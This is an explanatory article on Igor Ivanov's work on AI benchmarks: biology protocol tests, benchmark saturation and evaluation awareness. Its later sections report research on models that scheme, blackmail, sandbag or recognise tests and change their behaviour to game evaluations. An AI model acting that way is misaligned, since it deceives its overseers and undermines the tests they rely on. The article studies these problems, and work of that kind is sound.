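# Igor Ivanov on what AI capability benchmarks can and cannot show

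## Who is Igor Ivanov, and which of his writings concern AI benchmarks?

Igor Ivanov is a researcher who builds tests of AI models and writes about whether such tests measure what their makers intend. He is the sole author of BioLP-bench (2024), which tests how well language models understand written biology lab procedures. Since 2025 he has worked mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. He publishes mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and several of his older posts there are about the psychology of people who worry about AI or dismiss the worry. In its acknowledgements, *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* mentions a presentation he gave on evaluation awareness at Meridian, in Cambridge, and *a framework for eval awareness*, which came out of the MATS research-training programme, lists him among the people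 who discussed its ideas.

An evaluation (eval for short) is any structured test of an AI model, including its tasks, conditions and scoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Many benchmarks cover school subjects or programming. Dangerous-capability benchmarks cover knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, and developers run them to judge what precautions a model needs. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses BioLP-bench for this purpose, comparing the score of Meta's coding model CWM with those of three other openly available models. Such a score belongs in a safety report only if it is evidence about how dangerous a model is, and showing that takes a good deal of reasoning.

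### From a score to a harm

Suppose a model finds the fatal mistake in 80 of 100 laboratory protocols. Anyone who concludes from this that the model is dangerous has made three inferences. First, they infer from the score that the model can find mistakes in protocols generally, including those worded or laid out differently. Second, they infer that this skill would help a person working in a real lab get further than they would without the model. Third, they infer that this help would lead to harm, which requires someone with bad intentions, materials and time who would succeed only with the model's advice.

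Any of these inferences can fail even if the one before it was sound. A model may spot every error in a text and still be of little use to a beginner whose cultures keep dying from contamination he cannot see. Conclusions that a model is safe depend on the same reasoning. A developer who calls a model safe because it scored low is assuming that the score reflects the model's skill, but a low score can also come from an awkward question format or from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

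Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A written driving test is decent evidence that a learner knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can park, so it makes little sense to call the test valid or invalid without specifying the conclusion. One common check is convergent validity, the agreement between different tests meant to measure the same thing. If two bathroom scales differ by ten kilos, at least one is wrong, but you can't tell which from the readings alone.

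A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. If newspaper editors took a spelling test for seven-year-olds, nearly all of them would get full marks, which would be accurate but no use for picking the best editor.

A human baseline is the score of people who took the same test as a model, used to judge the model's score. A program that solves 70 of 100 chess puzzles looks strong if club players solved 40 and weak if they solved 95. The choice of people also matters, since beginners and grandmasters would give very different baselines.

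Uplift is how much better people do a real task with a model than with the help they would otherwise have. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners can grow a cell culture using textbooks and the internet, and 45 of 100 can do it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift, because the model answers the questions alone. Even if the model beats a human baseline, that only shows it did better than people on the test, not that it makes people better at the work.

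### The biology tests and the saturation paper, 2024 to early 2025

Ivanov's first work on this subject is *BioLP-bench: Measuring understanding of biological lab protocols by large language models*. It appeared in 2024 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, with an identifier dated 21 August. Later papers on protocol benchmarks cite it regularly. *BioPRM* (2026) gives his name correctly, but *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) misprints it as Ivan Ivanov, which may confuse readers who search for the paper by author.

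In its survey of science benchmarks, *K-Bench* (2026) places BioLP-bench in a small group of tests of laboratory procedure and describes its method as injecting errors into protocols and having models detect them. The model has to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. This is closer to what someone working in a lab needs than recalling a fact about a virus, so the results are somewhat better evidence of whether a model could help that person. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody in the test carries out an experiment.

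Around January 2025, in a discussion of OpenAI's biology tests, Ivanov compared his benchmark, BioLP-bench, with ProtocolQA, the protocol section of LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Ivanov wrote that BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA are supposed to evaluate similar things, but two models could score about equally well on ProtocolQA while one scored twice as high as the other on BioLP-bench. He concluded that "we might not measure things we think we measure", and added that no one knew the cause.

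This is an argument about convergent validity, directed against inferring skill from scores. If both scores reflected one general understanding of protocols, models that tie on one test should get similar scores on the other. The disagreement does not show which test is at fault, or whether both are sound measures of different skills. The remark is also a forum comment, not a study, though it comes from the person who built one of the two tests and had a strong incentive to present it as the better one.

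He was equally frank that he had used graduate students as his human baseline because he lacked money. LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists, and he doubted that the two groups of "experts" were comparable. This matters most when a developer reports that a model beats experts. Readers tend to take such a claim as a sign that the model could help people who know less than it does, but the claim means something different if the experts were students.

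The next work is *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, a February 2025 paper with Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI systems. Ivanov and Volkov (2025) note that models now get near-perfect scores on benchmarks only a few years old. They change the form of old multiple-choice questions, pairing them up or adding more wrong answers, to see whether the scores fall and spread out again.

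The paper matters in two ways for judging a model's skill from its benchmark score. First, a saturated benchmark cannot show which of two strong models is more skilled. Second, if a model's biology score drops when city names are added to the possible answers, the original score depended partly on the question format, because a biologist would immediately rule out Kyoto as the location of the pituitary gland. The paper does not address uplift, which is how much a model that passes would help a real person.

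### From what models can do to what they choose to do

BioLP-bench and the benchmarks in the saturation paper are capability tests, which measure what a model can do. An alignment evaluation tests what a model does when it could act differently, such as whether it deceives its user or switches off a monitoring system to reach a goal.

Capability tests and alignment evaluations differ in practice when the test-taker knows about the test. A student who knows she is sitting a maths exam still has to solve the equations. But a man who knows that researchers have planted a wallet on the pavement to see whether he returns it will return it, and they will learn nothing about his honesty. Unlike most capability tests, an alignment evaluation therefore needs the model to believe the situation is real, or at least to behave as it would if it were.

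The reasoning from result to risk changes too. The evaluator uses a model's behaviour in a made-up situation to infer how it will behave in deployment (ordinary use after release), rather than using a score to infer a skill. Harm follows if the model behaves badly in deployment and nobody stops it.

Ivanov took up this problem in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic* (Ivanov and dan_moken, 2025), posted on 24 May 2025. The post examined a benchmark from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Ivanov and his co-author tried to rewrite Apollo's scenarios until Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer classed them as tests, but had only modest success. The post lists the co-author by username, while *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) cites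 the work as by Ivanov and Kadochnikov.

Ivanov ends the post, now titled *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, by saying it is "unclear if current paradigm of alignment evaluations is viable at all". He argues that if a model does not believe in the scenario, "we don't measure things we want to measure". Some months earlier, he had questioned the validity of the biology tests, which measure capability rather than alignment, in nearly the same words.

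Timing partly explains why it moved at that point. Apollo had just reported, in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*, that the model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning up to 33% of the time in one version of a sandbagging test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) gives figures from Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn of 1–2% for the same Claude model and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The gap between 33% and 1–2% for a single model suggests that these rates depend heavily on the test, so they are poor evidence of a trend. They do show that by 2025 the problem could be studied in models people were using.

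In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical work, Ivanov wrote that in his experience, an unusual task calling for covert misbehaviour was often enough to make a model suspect a test, however realistic he tried to make the rest. He cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which models had the chance to blackmail someone. They did so much less often when they mentioned being in an evaluation than when they believed the situation was real.

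Ivanov's older post *LLMs can strategically deceive while doing gain-of-function research* had already combined biology and deception. Gain-of-function research refers to experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties.

### The later posts on evaluation awareness

Since then Ivanov has written about little else. In *igor ivanov s shortform*, a running page of brief notes, he pointed to a finding about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had planted false labels in some of its tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label marked the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities.

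A model that refuses because it recognizes a dangerous-capability test will score below its real ability. In that case, the capability test has the same weakness as an alignment evaluation. Ivanov noted that the model's written reasoning still showed that it recognized the test, so people who read the reasoning could catch this, "at least for now".

In early 2026 he posted a similar note on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment.

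His longer posts move from diagnosing problems to suggesting remedies. One discusses what the words "evaluation" and "deployment" mean, and *a framework for eval awareness* refers readers to it. In another, he called the mainstream way of building realistic alignment evaluations a dead end. He then argued that greater realism would not be enough unless developers also changed how they train models, and investigated which parts of training make models aware that they are being evaluated. He and his colleagues have also proposed LURE, a method that replays realistic conversations with a model and adds a safety-relevant test at the end.

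A more recent post discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo. They found that reasoning about the situation itself increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during capabilities training. If other developers see the same effect, ordinary training will keep recreating the problem that better-written test scenarios are meant to solve, which would support Ivanov's view that realism alone is not enough.

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does elsewhere, in which case its results would still be informative. *A framework for eval awareness* uses the term "evaluation gaming" for cases where a model recognises a test and behaves strategically to get a better outcome from it. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* treats consistent behaviour as the real goal, because very capable models will probably always be able to spot a test. Ivanov's worry depends on models both recognising tests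 and changing their behaviour in response, and the blackmail and GPT-5 cases are his evidence for the change in behaviour.

He has written much more about whether tests are valid than about what governments should do. The scheming post comes closest to discussing practice when it says that, as far as its authors know, developers use Apollo's benchmark, so the benchmark's shortcomings have real-world consequences. His proposals are for people who design tests, train models or fund research. Readers have to infer his position on mandatory testing, or on the score at which a regulator should step in, from what he thinks of the tests.

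## Does a high score on a biology benchmark mean that a model could help someone in a laboratory?

BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA both test whether a model can work out what is wrong with a set of lab instructions. In BioLP-bench, which covers protocols for 11 common techniques, the model has to describe the fatal mistake in its own words, and a second model grades the answer. ProtocolQA gives the model more help. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, each question includes a hypothetical result of following a flawed protocol, and the model picks from a list the step that needs changing or adding. Meta ran a version with 82 questions.

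### The exchange with Luca Righetti

Ivanov compared the two tests in a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), a post by Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The post examined OpenAI's claim that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, because that takes hands-on skills that a model cannot replace. OpenAI released o1-preview before finishing its laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests, including ProtocolQA. Righetti pointed out that o1-preview had scored about as well on ProtocolQA as human experts with internet access, which is hardly evidence that it can't help.

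Ivanov commented that what he found craziest was how badly the tests agreed with each other. Righetti replied by asking whether the problem survives a comparison with human experts. On ProtocolQA the experts scored 79% and o1-preview 81%. On BioLP-bench they scored 38% and 36%. To Righetti this looked like one test being "twice as hard" as the other. He would have been more troubled if o1-preview had matched the experts on one test and not on the other. (Open Philanthropy had funded ProtocolQA, so each man had a tie to one of the tests.)

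Ivanov agreed that the o1-preview figures seemed consistent. He had been thinking instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| Human experts | 79% | 38% |

These models all date from 2024 and have long since had successors, so the scores are now useful only for judging the tests.

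### Do the two tests really conflict?

The three models finish in the same order on both tests. This is weak evidence in the tests' favour, since two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six. Ivanov objects to the size of the gaps between the scores. GPT-4o leads Claude by five points on ProtocolQA and by ten on BioLP-bench, where its score is more than double Claude's.

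Guessing could explain some of this. Righetti put the score from random guessing on ProtocolQA at 20%, which implies five options per question. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*) on average. By this formula, Claude knew 35% of the answers and GPT-4o knew 41%. Correcting for guessing widens the gap a little, but the ratio of 41 to 35 is still much smaller than the ratio of 17 to 7.

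However, in *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse's announcement of the benchmark, Rodriques (2024) warned that models can beat chance by ruling out unlikely distractors (wrong options) and guessing among the rest. If they rule out enough distractors that a guess succeeds 44% of the time, then Claude knew 7% of the answers and GPT-4o knew 16%, almost exactly their scores on BioLP-bench. But the same correction gives o1-preview 66%, and it scored only 36% on BioLP-bench. So guessing can explain the results for the two models Ivanov picked, but not for all three at once.

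Righetti's explanation fits the scores better. A harder test lowers everyone's score, and a common assumption in test theory is that it divides everyone's odds of a right answer by the same factor. If we start from the ProtocolQA scores, apply the plain 20% correction and divide the odds by five, we get predicted BioLP-bench scores of 10% for Claude (the actual score was 7%), 12% for GPT-4o (actual 17%), 39% for o1-preview (actual 36%) and 36% for the experts (actual 38%). Five is roughly the factor that fits best, and a decent match is easy to get with only four scores to fit. Still, the only large discrepancy is the gap between Claude and GPT-4o, which is ten points instead of the predicted two or three.

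Luck could account for that. On 82 questions, five percentage points is about four questions. If Claude got four right by good luck and GPT-4o missed four by bad luck, their true levels on ProtocolQA would be about 43% and 58%, and the same calculation would predict 7.5% and 15% on BioLP-bench. Luck on this scale is ordinary, since a model that would average 50% in the long run will score between 39% and 61% on 95 out of 100 tests of that length. OpenAI reported 57% for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, not 53%, so the same model's scores in two reports differed by almost as much as the gap Ivanov was relying on. This assumes that his figures came from a set of about 82 questions. If they did, his example does not show that the tests conflict.

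Meta's 2026 report contains better evidence for his view. Meta tested four models on BioLP-bench and on its own protocol test, the BioProtocol Proxy, which has 400 multiple-choice questions.

| | BioProtocol Proxy (multiple choice) | BioLP-bench (written answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.0% ± 4.7 | 12.5% ± 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.3% ± 4.8 | 25.0% ± 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.0% ± 4.8 | 15.9% ± 2.6 |
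| CWM | 43.6% ± 4.7 | 17.7% ± 2.7 |

Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b tie on the multiple-choice test, but gpt-oss-120b scores twice as high on BioLP-bench. Ivanov described the same pattern in another pair of models. The order also changes, with Qwen3-Coder first on Meta's test and last on Ivanov's. If BioLP-bench were only a harder test of the same skill, gpt-oss-120b should have led by roughly 15 points on multiple choice. Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of that lead, because the margins of error are about five points.

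I would not treat those margins as exact, because Meta warns that they mix variation between questions with variation between repeated answers to the same question. Unlike ProtocolQA, the BioProtocol Proxy covers protocols for low-risk organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. One possible cause of the split is that gpt-oss-120b ran on its "high" reasoning setting, while Qwen3-Coder has no such setting. Long reasoning may help more when a model has to search a whole protocol for a fault than when it has to choose from a list.

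Meta's results also include a case close to the one Righetti said would trouble him. gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of troubleshooting questions about virology experiments, while human experts scored 22%. But the same model fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA.

How much this means depends on who the experts were. In this exchange, Ivanov doubted whether his graduate students were comparable with LAB-Bench's scientists. Righetti had raised the same doubt, and had also wondered how much time each group had. The doubt undermines Ivanov's own reply, because if PhD-level scientists would have scored, say, 55% on BioLP-bench, then o1-preview matched the experts on ProtocolQA but fell well short of them on BioLP-bench. That is the inconsistency Ivanov was looking for and did not find.

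OpenAI's later tests give some idea of how much a list of options helps. OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA questions to require a short written answer. Experts scored 54% on that version, and in 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8%, far below what the much older o1-preview scored with options. These were different experts from before, so the drop from 79% to 54% is not purely an effect of the format. But blind guessing would explain only about five of those 25 points.

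To settle the question, someone would need to run a few dozen models on both tests several times under the same conditions. They would also need a written version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice version of BioLP-bench, and one group of people to take all the versions. If the tests agreed once their formats matched, the difference in format had caused the disagreement. If models that tied on one written test still differed by a factor of two on the other, the tests would be measuring different skills, and a developer would have to say which skill matters for the risk it is assessing.

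Nobody seems to have done this. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, worked at the right scale, running 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, but did not include BioLP-bench. The format problem may shrink as benchmarks change. LAB-Bench's successor, LABBench2, has moved towards open-response questions, according to *LifeSciBench*, a 2026 preprint from OpenAI.

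### From finding errors on paper to working at the bench

Protocol tests could all agree with each other and still be poor predictors of how well a person would do the work in a laboratory. In a short LessWrong comment, a writer who appears to be Ivanov, and who has worked in a wet lab, says that existing CBRN tests have "quite a limited power to predict real bio risks", because lab work takes manual skills that are hard to write down and hard to measure. He was looking forward to a study that would test how well novices did in a lab with a model.

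Anson Ho and Arden Berg reached a similar view after reviewing eight AI developers' biology tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) criticise ProtocolQA in particular. Its makers plant the errors, and it is unclear how closely these resemble the errors people make in practice. Someone with bad intentions could also look up the correct published protocol, so it is unclear what spotting the planted error shows about such a person. They think the VCT is more informative because it tests practical knowledge that is rarely published.

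Developers also run non-public tests, but Ho and Berg found that most of the descriptions gave too little detail for an outsider to know what the tests measured. They also noted that written tests mostly miss two obstacles, physical skill and access to a well-equipped lab. They suspect that sceptics overrate physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to treat it as much more important than other bottlenecks. Overall, they concluded that the tests make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but are not strong evidence for it.

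The problem of planted errors can be fixed. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, built BenchBench-Protocol from changes that scientists had actually made to get published protocols to work. In Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Claude Opus 5 scores highest with 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 with 47.1%. The benchmark's problems are more realistic than ProtocolQA's, though the model still only has to answer in writing.

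The people who make such tests know the tests' limits but still defend using them. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that tests are better evidence than reasoning from first principles, and much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory trials. These are fair reasons to run the tests, but we need trials with people to learn how much a given score should worry us.

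### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little lab experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers switched on, so classifiers cannot explain a weak result. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. They received objectives and safety training, but no protocols.

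The trial mainly measured how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. This does not show that the models were useless, because only nine people succeeded. Even if ten people with models had completed the sequence, against five without, the difference would not have met the usual standard of statistical significance.

The more detailed results lean towards some benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but excluding the others after random assignment makes that comparison less trustworthy. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

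Because there were so few successes, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that having an AI model multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with an AI model as well, with an interval from 15 to 52. That range includes both a reduction in the number who succeed and more than a doubling. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. The trial therefore doesn't establish that there was no uplift, or that the uplift was 40%.

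The trial is relevant to Ivanov's argument because Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. Even so, the models gave participants no large, visible advantage in the laboratory, partly because participants had trouble getting accurate answers from them. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a task that called for specific ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the participants with models found them less helpful as the weeks went on.

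A separate study shows that the setting matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written biology benchmarks instead of lab work. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. Yet they did worse than the models did alone, so they didn't get all the correct answers the models could give. Novices don't always do worse than the model they use. Righetti noted that OpenAI reported novices' scores on one set of long written questions rising from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, but later reported a score near zero for GPT-4o by itself. He acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between.

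The trial doesn't directly measure danger either. Before it was published, Ho and Berg warned that laboratory studies can overstate or understate uplift. Giving participants a fully equipped lab removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, which could inflate the measured uplift. But a real attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks and care far more about succeeding, so a study could also understate it.

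There is little newer evidence. A 2025 laboratory study by Romero-Severson and colleagues also found a small, non-significant benefit, but it had only ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs wrote clearly better plans with its models than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable and nobody carried them out. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and the models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

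The trial also cannot show whether BioLP-bench or ProtocolQA better predicts uplift, because participants were free to switch between models. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign novices to models that score the same on one test but differently on the other, such as Ivanov's original pair, and see whether those with the higher-scoring model get further. With success rates as low as those in the 2025 trial, this would require far more than 153 people.

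## Can a benchmark that models have nearly mastered be made useful again?

Models have nearly mastered many of the written tests that developers rely on, and harder ones are expensive to make. If a new test has 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, having two experts attempt every task takes 3,200 hours. In a 2025 paper, Ivanov and Volkov proposed a much cheaper method, keeping the old questions but asking them in a more awkward way.

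They tried this on three multiple-choice benchmarks. WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that could be relevant to making weapons. It has four options per question, and the best models of the time scored 80–90%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also has four options, and the best models scored 40–70%. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and has ten options, and scores on it were similar to those on GPQA.

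### Two questions at once

In the main experiment, the model received two questions together and had to reply with only a two-digit number, one digit for each answer. Scores fell sharply, although Ivanov and Volkov had expected models to recall facts just as well as before. Smaller models tended to lose more than larger ones, and the losses were greatest on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o mini got only a third as many questions right as it had on the original.

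To check whether the format had confused the models, Ivanov and Volkov merged each pair of WMDP-bio questions into a single question whose options were all the possible combinations of answers. Scores fell again, by more similar amounts across models. They concluded that models struggle with two questions however the questions are laid out. That doesn't quite follow, because merging two four-option questions produces 16 options, and a later experiment in the same paper found that extra options lower scores even without pairing.

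They also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on a small set of paired questions from WMDP's chemistry section. Both models then did better on pairs from the other benchmarks, but still clearly worse than on single questions. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave no statistically significant gain for any model. Unfamiliarity with pairs therefore explains some of the drop, though a few examples are not enough to overcome it.

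### Did the paper score pairs or single questions?

How much of the drop is left to explain depends on how pairs are scored. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that gets a share *p* of single questions right, with independent errors, will get *p*² of the pairs right, a relative fall of 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.8 the score drops to 64%, a relative fall of 20%, and at *p* = 0.6 it drops to 36%, a fall of 40%. So weaker models lose more, as Ivanov and Volkov found, even if the paired format doesn't make the questions harder. Fine-tuning couldn't close this gap, because the loss doesn't depend on how familiar the model is with the format.

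The paper is unclear about whether this applies. It says the model had to choose "the correct combination of answers", which suggests that a pair counted only if both answers were right. But according to the caption of the chart comparing the two pairing formats, the drops are "calculated per individual question". If that is also true of the other charts, squaring explains none of their results.

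Squaring would not explain all of the lost score. It would cut GPT-4o mini's MMLU-Pro score by two-thirds only if the model's single-question score were as low as 33%. It would also produce similar losses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, since models scored about the same on both, but the losses on MMLU-Pro were larger. Pairing probably made the questions harder for the models, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

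### Wrong answers that no biologist would choose

The large drop on MMLU-Pro made Ivanov and Volkov suspect that the number of options mattered. They added city names to WMDP-bio questions as wrong answers, shuffled the options because models tend to favour certain positions, and averaged three runs. In relative terms, scores fell by 9–13% when the number of options went from 4 to 10, and by 11–17% when it went from 4 to 26.

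Guessing accounts for only a small part of this. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 85% with four options, 82% with ten and just under 81% with 26. Those are relative drops of about 3.5% and 5%, and they would be smaller if the model could rule out some options, for example by telling a city from a biological term. The drops that Ivanov and Volkov observed would take this model from 85% to 74–77% at ten options, below the 80% it knows. Guessing alone could produce a 9% drop only in a model that started at about 69%, and the best models started well above that.

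Other researchers have found effects of very different sizes. *CLEAR* (2026) varies the number of wrong options in medical questions. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% with one wrong option to 56.8% with four. The guessing calculation predicts about 64% with four. Each extra option usually lowered accuracy by less than the one before, which fits the small further drop between 10 and 26 options on WMDP-bio.

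But a benchmark maker can't count on absurd options to lower scores by a tenth. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o and the Llama models on school maths problems, although all the models showed one on a second set of reasoning questions. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, ran nearly the reverse of the city experiment. Removing three options that GPT-4o had never picked raised its score only from 71.7% to 73.1%.

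### Re-MMLU

Ivanov and Volkov combined both changes in Resurrected MMLU, or Re-MMLU, which pairs the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and raises the number of options from four to ten. They published the full benchmark but tested models only on a small version, built from a subset chosen to represent MMLU as a whole. Every model did worse than on the original. The larger models scored within about five points of their MMLU-Pro results, on average, while smaller ones scored below 10%.

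Random guessing among ten options would earn 10% if each question counted separately, but 1% if a model had to get both questions in a pair right. The small models' low scores therefore mean that either Re-MMLU counted only complete pairs, or these models often failed to give a usable answer. Ivanov and Volkov suspected that small models could not decode the paired questions.

The match with MMLU-Pro would be valuable if it held up, because Re-MMLU took very little work, while MMLU-Pro required subject experts. The match surprised Ivanov and Volkov, who could only speculate about the cause. It may be partly due to scoring: if only complete pairs count, a model that gets 85% of single questions right will get about 72% of pairs right, even though the questions are no harder. Two tests can also produce the same average for unrelated reasons. Showing that Re-MMLU can stand in for MMLU-Pro would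 require checking that the two rank many models in the same order.

### Lower scores do not always separate models

Making a saturated benchmark harder doesn't necessarily make it better at telling strong models apart. Imagine two models that score 90% and 85% on 1,000 questions. The last column of this table shows the gap between their scores divided by its standard error, which measures how far luck alone would typically move the gap.

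| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single questions | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same questions as 500 pairs, both answers required | 81.0% | 72.3% | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 questions with extra options that cut both scores by 12% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Requiring both answers widens the gap in points but halves the number of items to score, so the test is no better at telling the two models apart. Adding options makes it worse at this if both models lose the same share of their scores. Ivanov and Volkov saw roughly this with the city names, where all the models declined in a similar way, and they counted this consistency in favour of adding options. Adding options does make a benchmark reliably harder, but a uniform drop doesn't help it rank models, which a benchmark also needs to do.

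Pairing is more promising because its effect varied between models. However, that variation reflects how well each model handles the format, which may have little to do with how much biology it knows.

### Reasoning models

Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, to be more resistant, but they left testing this to others. Nobody appears to have run Re-MMLU on such models, but Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *REST*. They gave 34 models prompts containing several questions each and scored every question separately, so squaring doesn't affect their results. Each question appeared once in every position, so the order didn't favour some questions over others.

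| | One question at a time | Several at once |
|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** (2–5 questions) | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| o3-mini | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.8% | 68.0% |
| **GSM8K, school maths** (3–12 questions) | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| **AIME 2024, competition maths** (2–5 questions) | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 52.5% |

The expectation was right for easy questions. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K did not drop even with up to 12 problems in a prompt, so combining questions does not make a test that simple useful again. Scores fell moderately on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and severely on competition maths.

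The method did restore differences between models on MATH500, a set of maths problems that many models had nearly mastered. Two of DeepSeek's smaller models scored 93.0% and 94.6% when given one question at a time, but 66.8% and 89.0% when given several at once. This is the best evidence for the general idea, and the scoring did not cause the wider gap, because Pan and colleagues scored each question separately.

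It is less clear that the gap reflects ability in maths. Pan and colleagues examined errors on AIME and found that DeepSeek-R1 often skipped later questions. Weaker models tended to spend too much of their reasoning on the first question, and some repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Models trained to reason briefly did better. On MATH500, one model scored slightly higher than another on single questions, 95.0% to 93.8%, but far lower when given several at once, 60.8% to 83.3%. This difference is useful to someone choosing a model for long, messy requests, but it would mislead someone asking which model knows more maths.

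Reasoning doesn't keep models from losing accuracy when the list of options is long, either. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.6% with 4 options to 35.6% with 32, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 57.5% to 24.9%. The lower odds of guessing correctly would have reduced Gemini's score only to about 59%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested up to 640 options and found that accuracy kept falling, including for a strong proprietary model. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not stop the decline, though the researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is not representative of current reasoning models. Whether a current model would struggle with city names is still unknown.

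### Does a harder format say more about risk?

People who want a model's help ask in their own words. They don't ask two unrelated questions at once or offer 26 possible answers. If a model scores 85% on the plain version of a biology test and 60% on the awkward version, it has the same knowledge in both cases, and the plain version is closer to what a user would get from it. (Even that is some way from uplift, as the laboratory trial showed.)

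This drawback is serious for a dangerous-capability benchmark, because the awkward format could make a model look less dangerous than it is. That is a worse mistake than failing to separate two models that both know the material. The proposal makes more sense for general benchmarks like MMLU, where a misleadingly low score does less damage, or as a test of how reliably a model recalls what it knows.

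Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that a near-perfect score on a valid benchmark can simply mean that models have mastered the task. If models know nearly everything on WMDP-bio, a developer assessing risk should accept that as the result.

### How many benchmarks are saturated now?

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the spread of the top five scores on each with the spread that chance would produce. By this measure, 29 were highly saturated. The figure is rough, because more than half of the benchmarks changed saturation category when the researchers varied their settings, though mostly to a neighbouring one. The measure also counts benchmarks as saturated when the top models have similarly low scores.

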